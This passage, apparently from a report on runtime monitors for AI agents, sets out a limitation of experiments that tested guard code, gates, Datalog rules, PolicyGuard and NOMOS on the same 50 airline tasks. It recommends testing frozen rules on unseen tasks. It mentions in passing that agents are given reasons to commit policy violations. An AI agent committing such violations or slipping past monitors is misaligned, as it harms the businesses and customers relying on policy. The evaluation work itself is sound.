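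A narrower limitation of the experiments on monitors is that solver preconditions, guard code, gates, Datalog rules, PolicyGuard and NOMOS were all tested on versions of the same 50 airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark in which the tools permit violations, the violations show up in the final database and the tasks give agents a reason to commit them, but they found none. They had also written their gates for the same tasks they tested them on, and they recommend freezing the rules and then testing on tasks that nobody has used before. The retailer could do this by writing its rules from half of last year's refund requests and testing the monitor on the other half.
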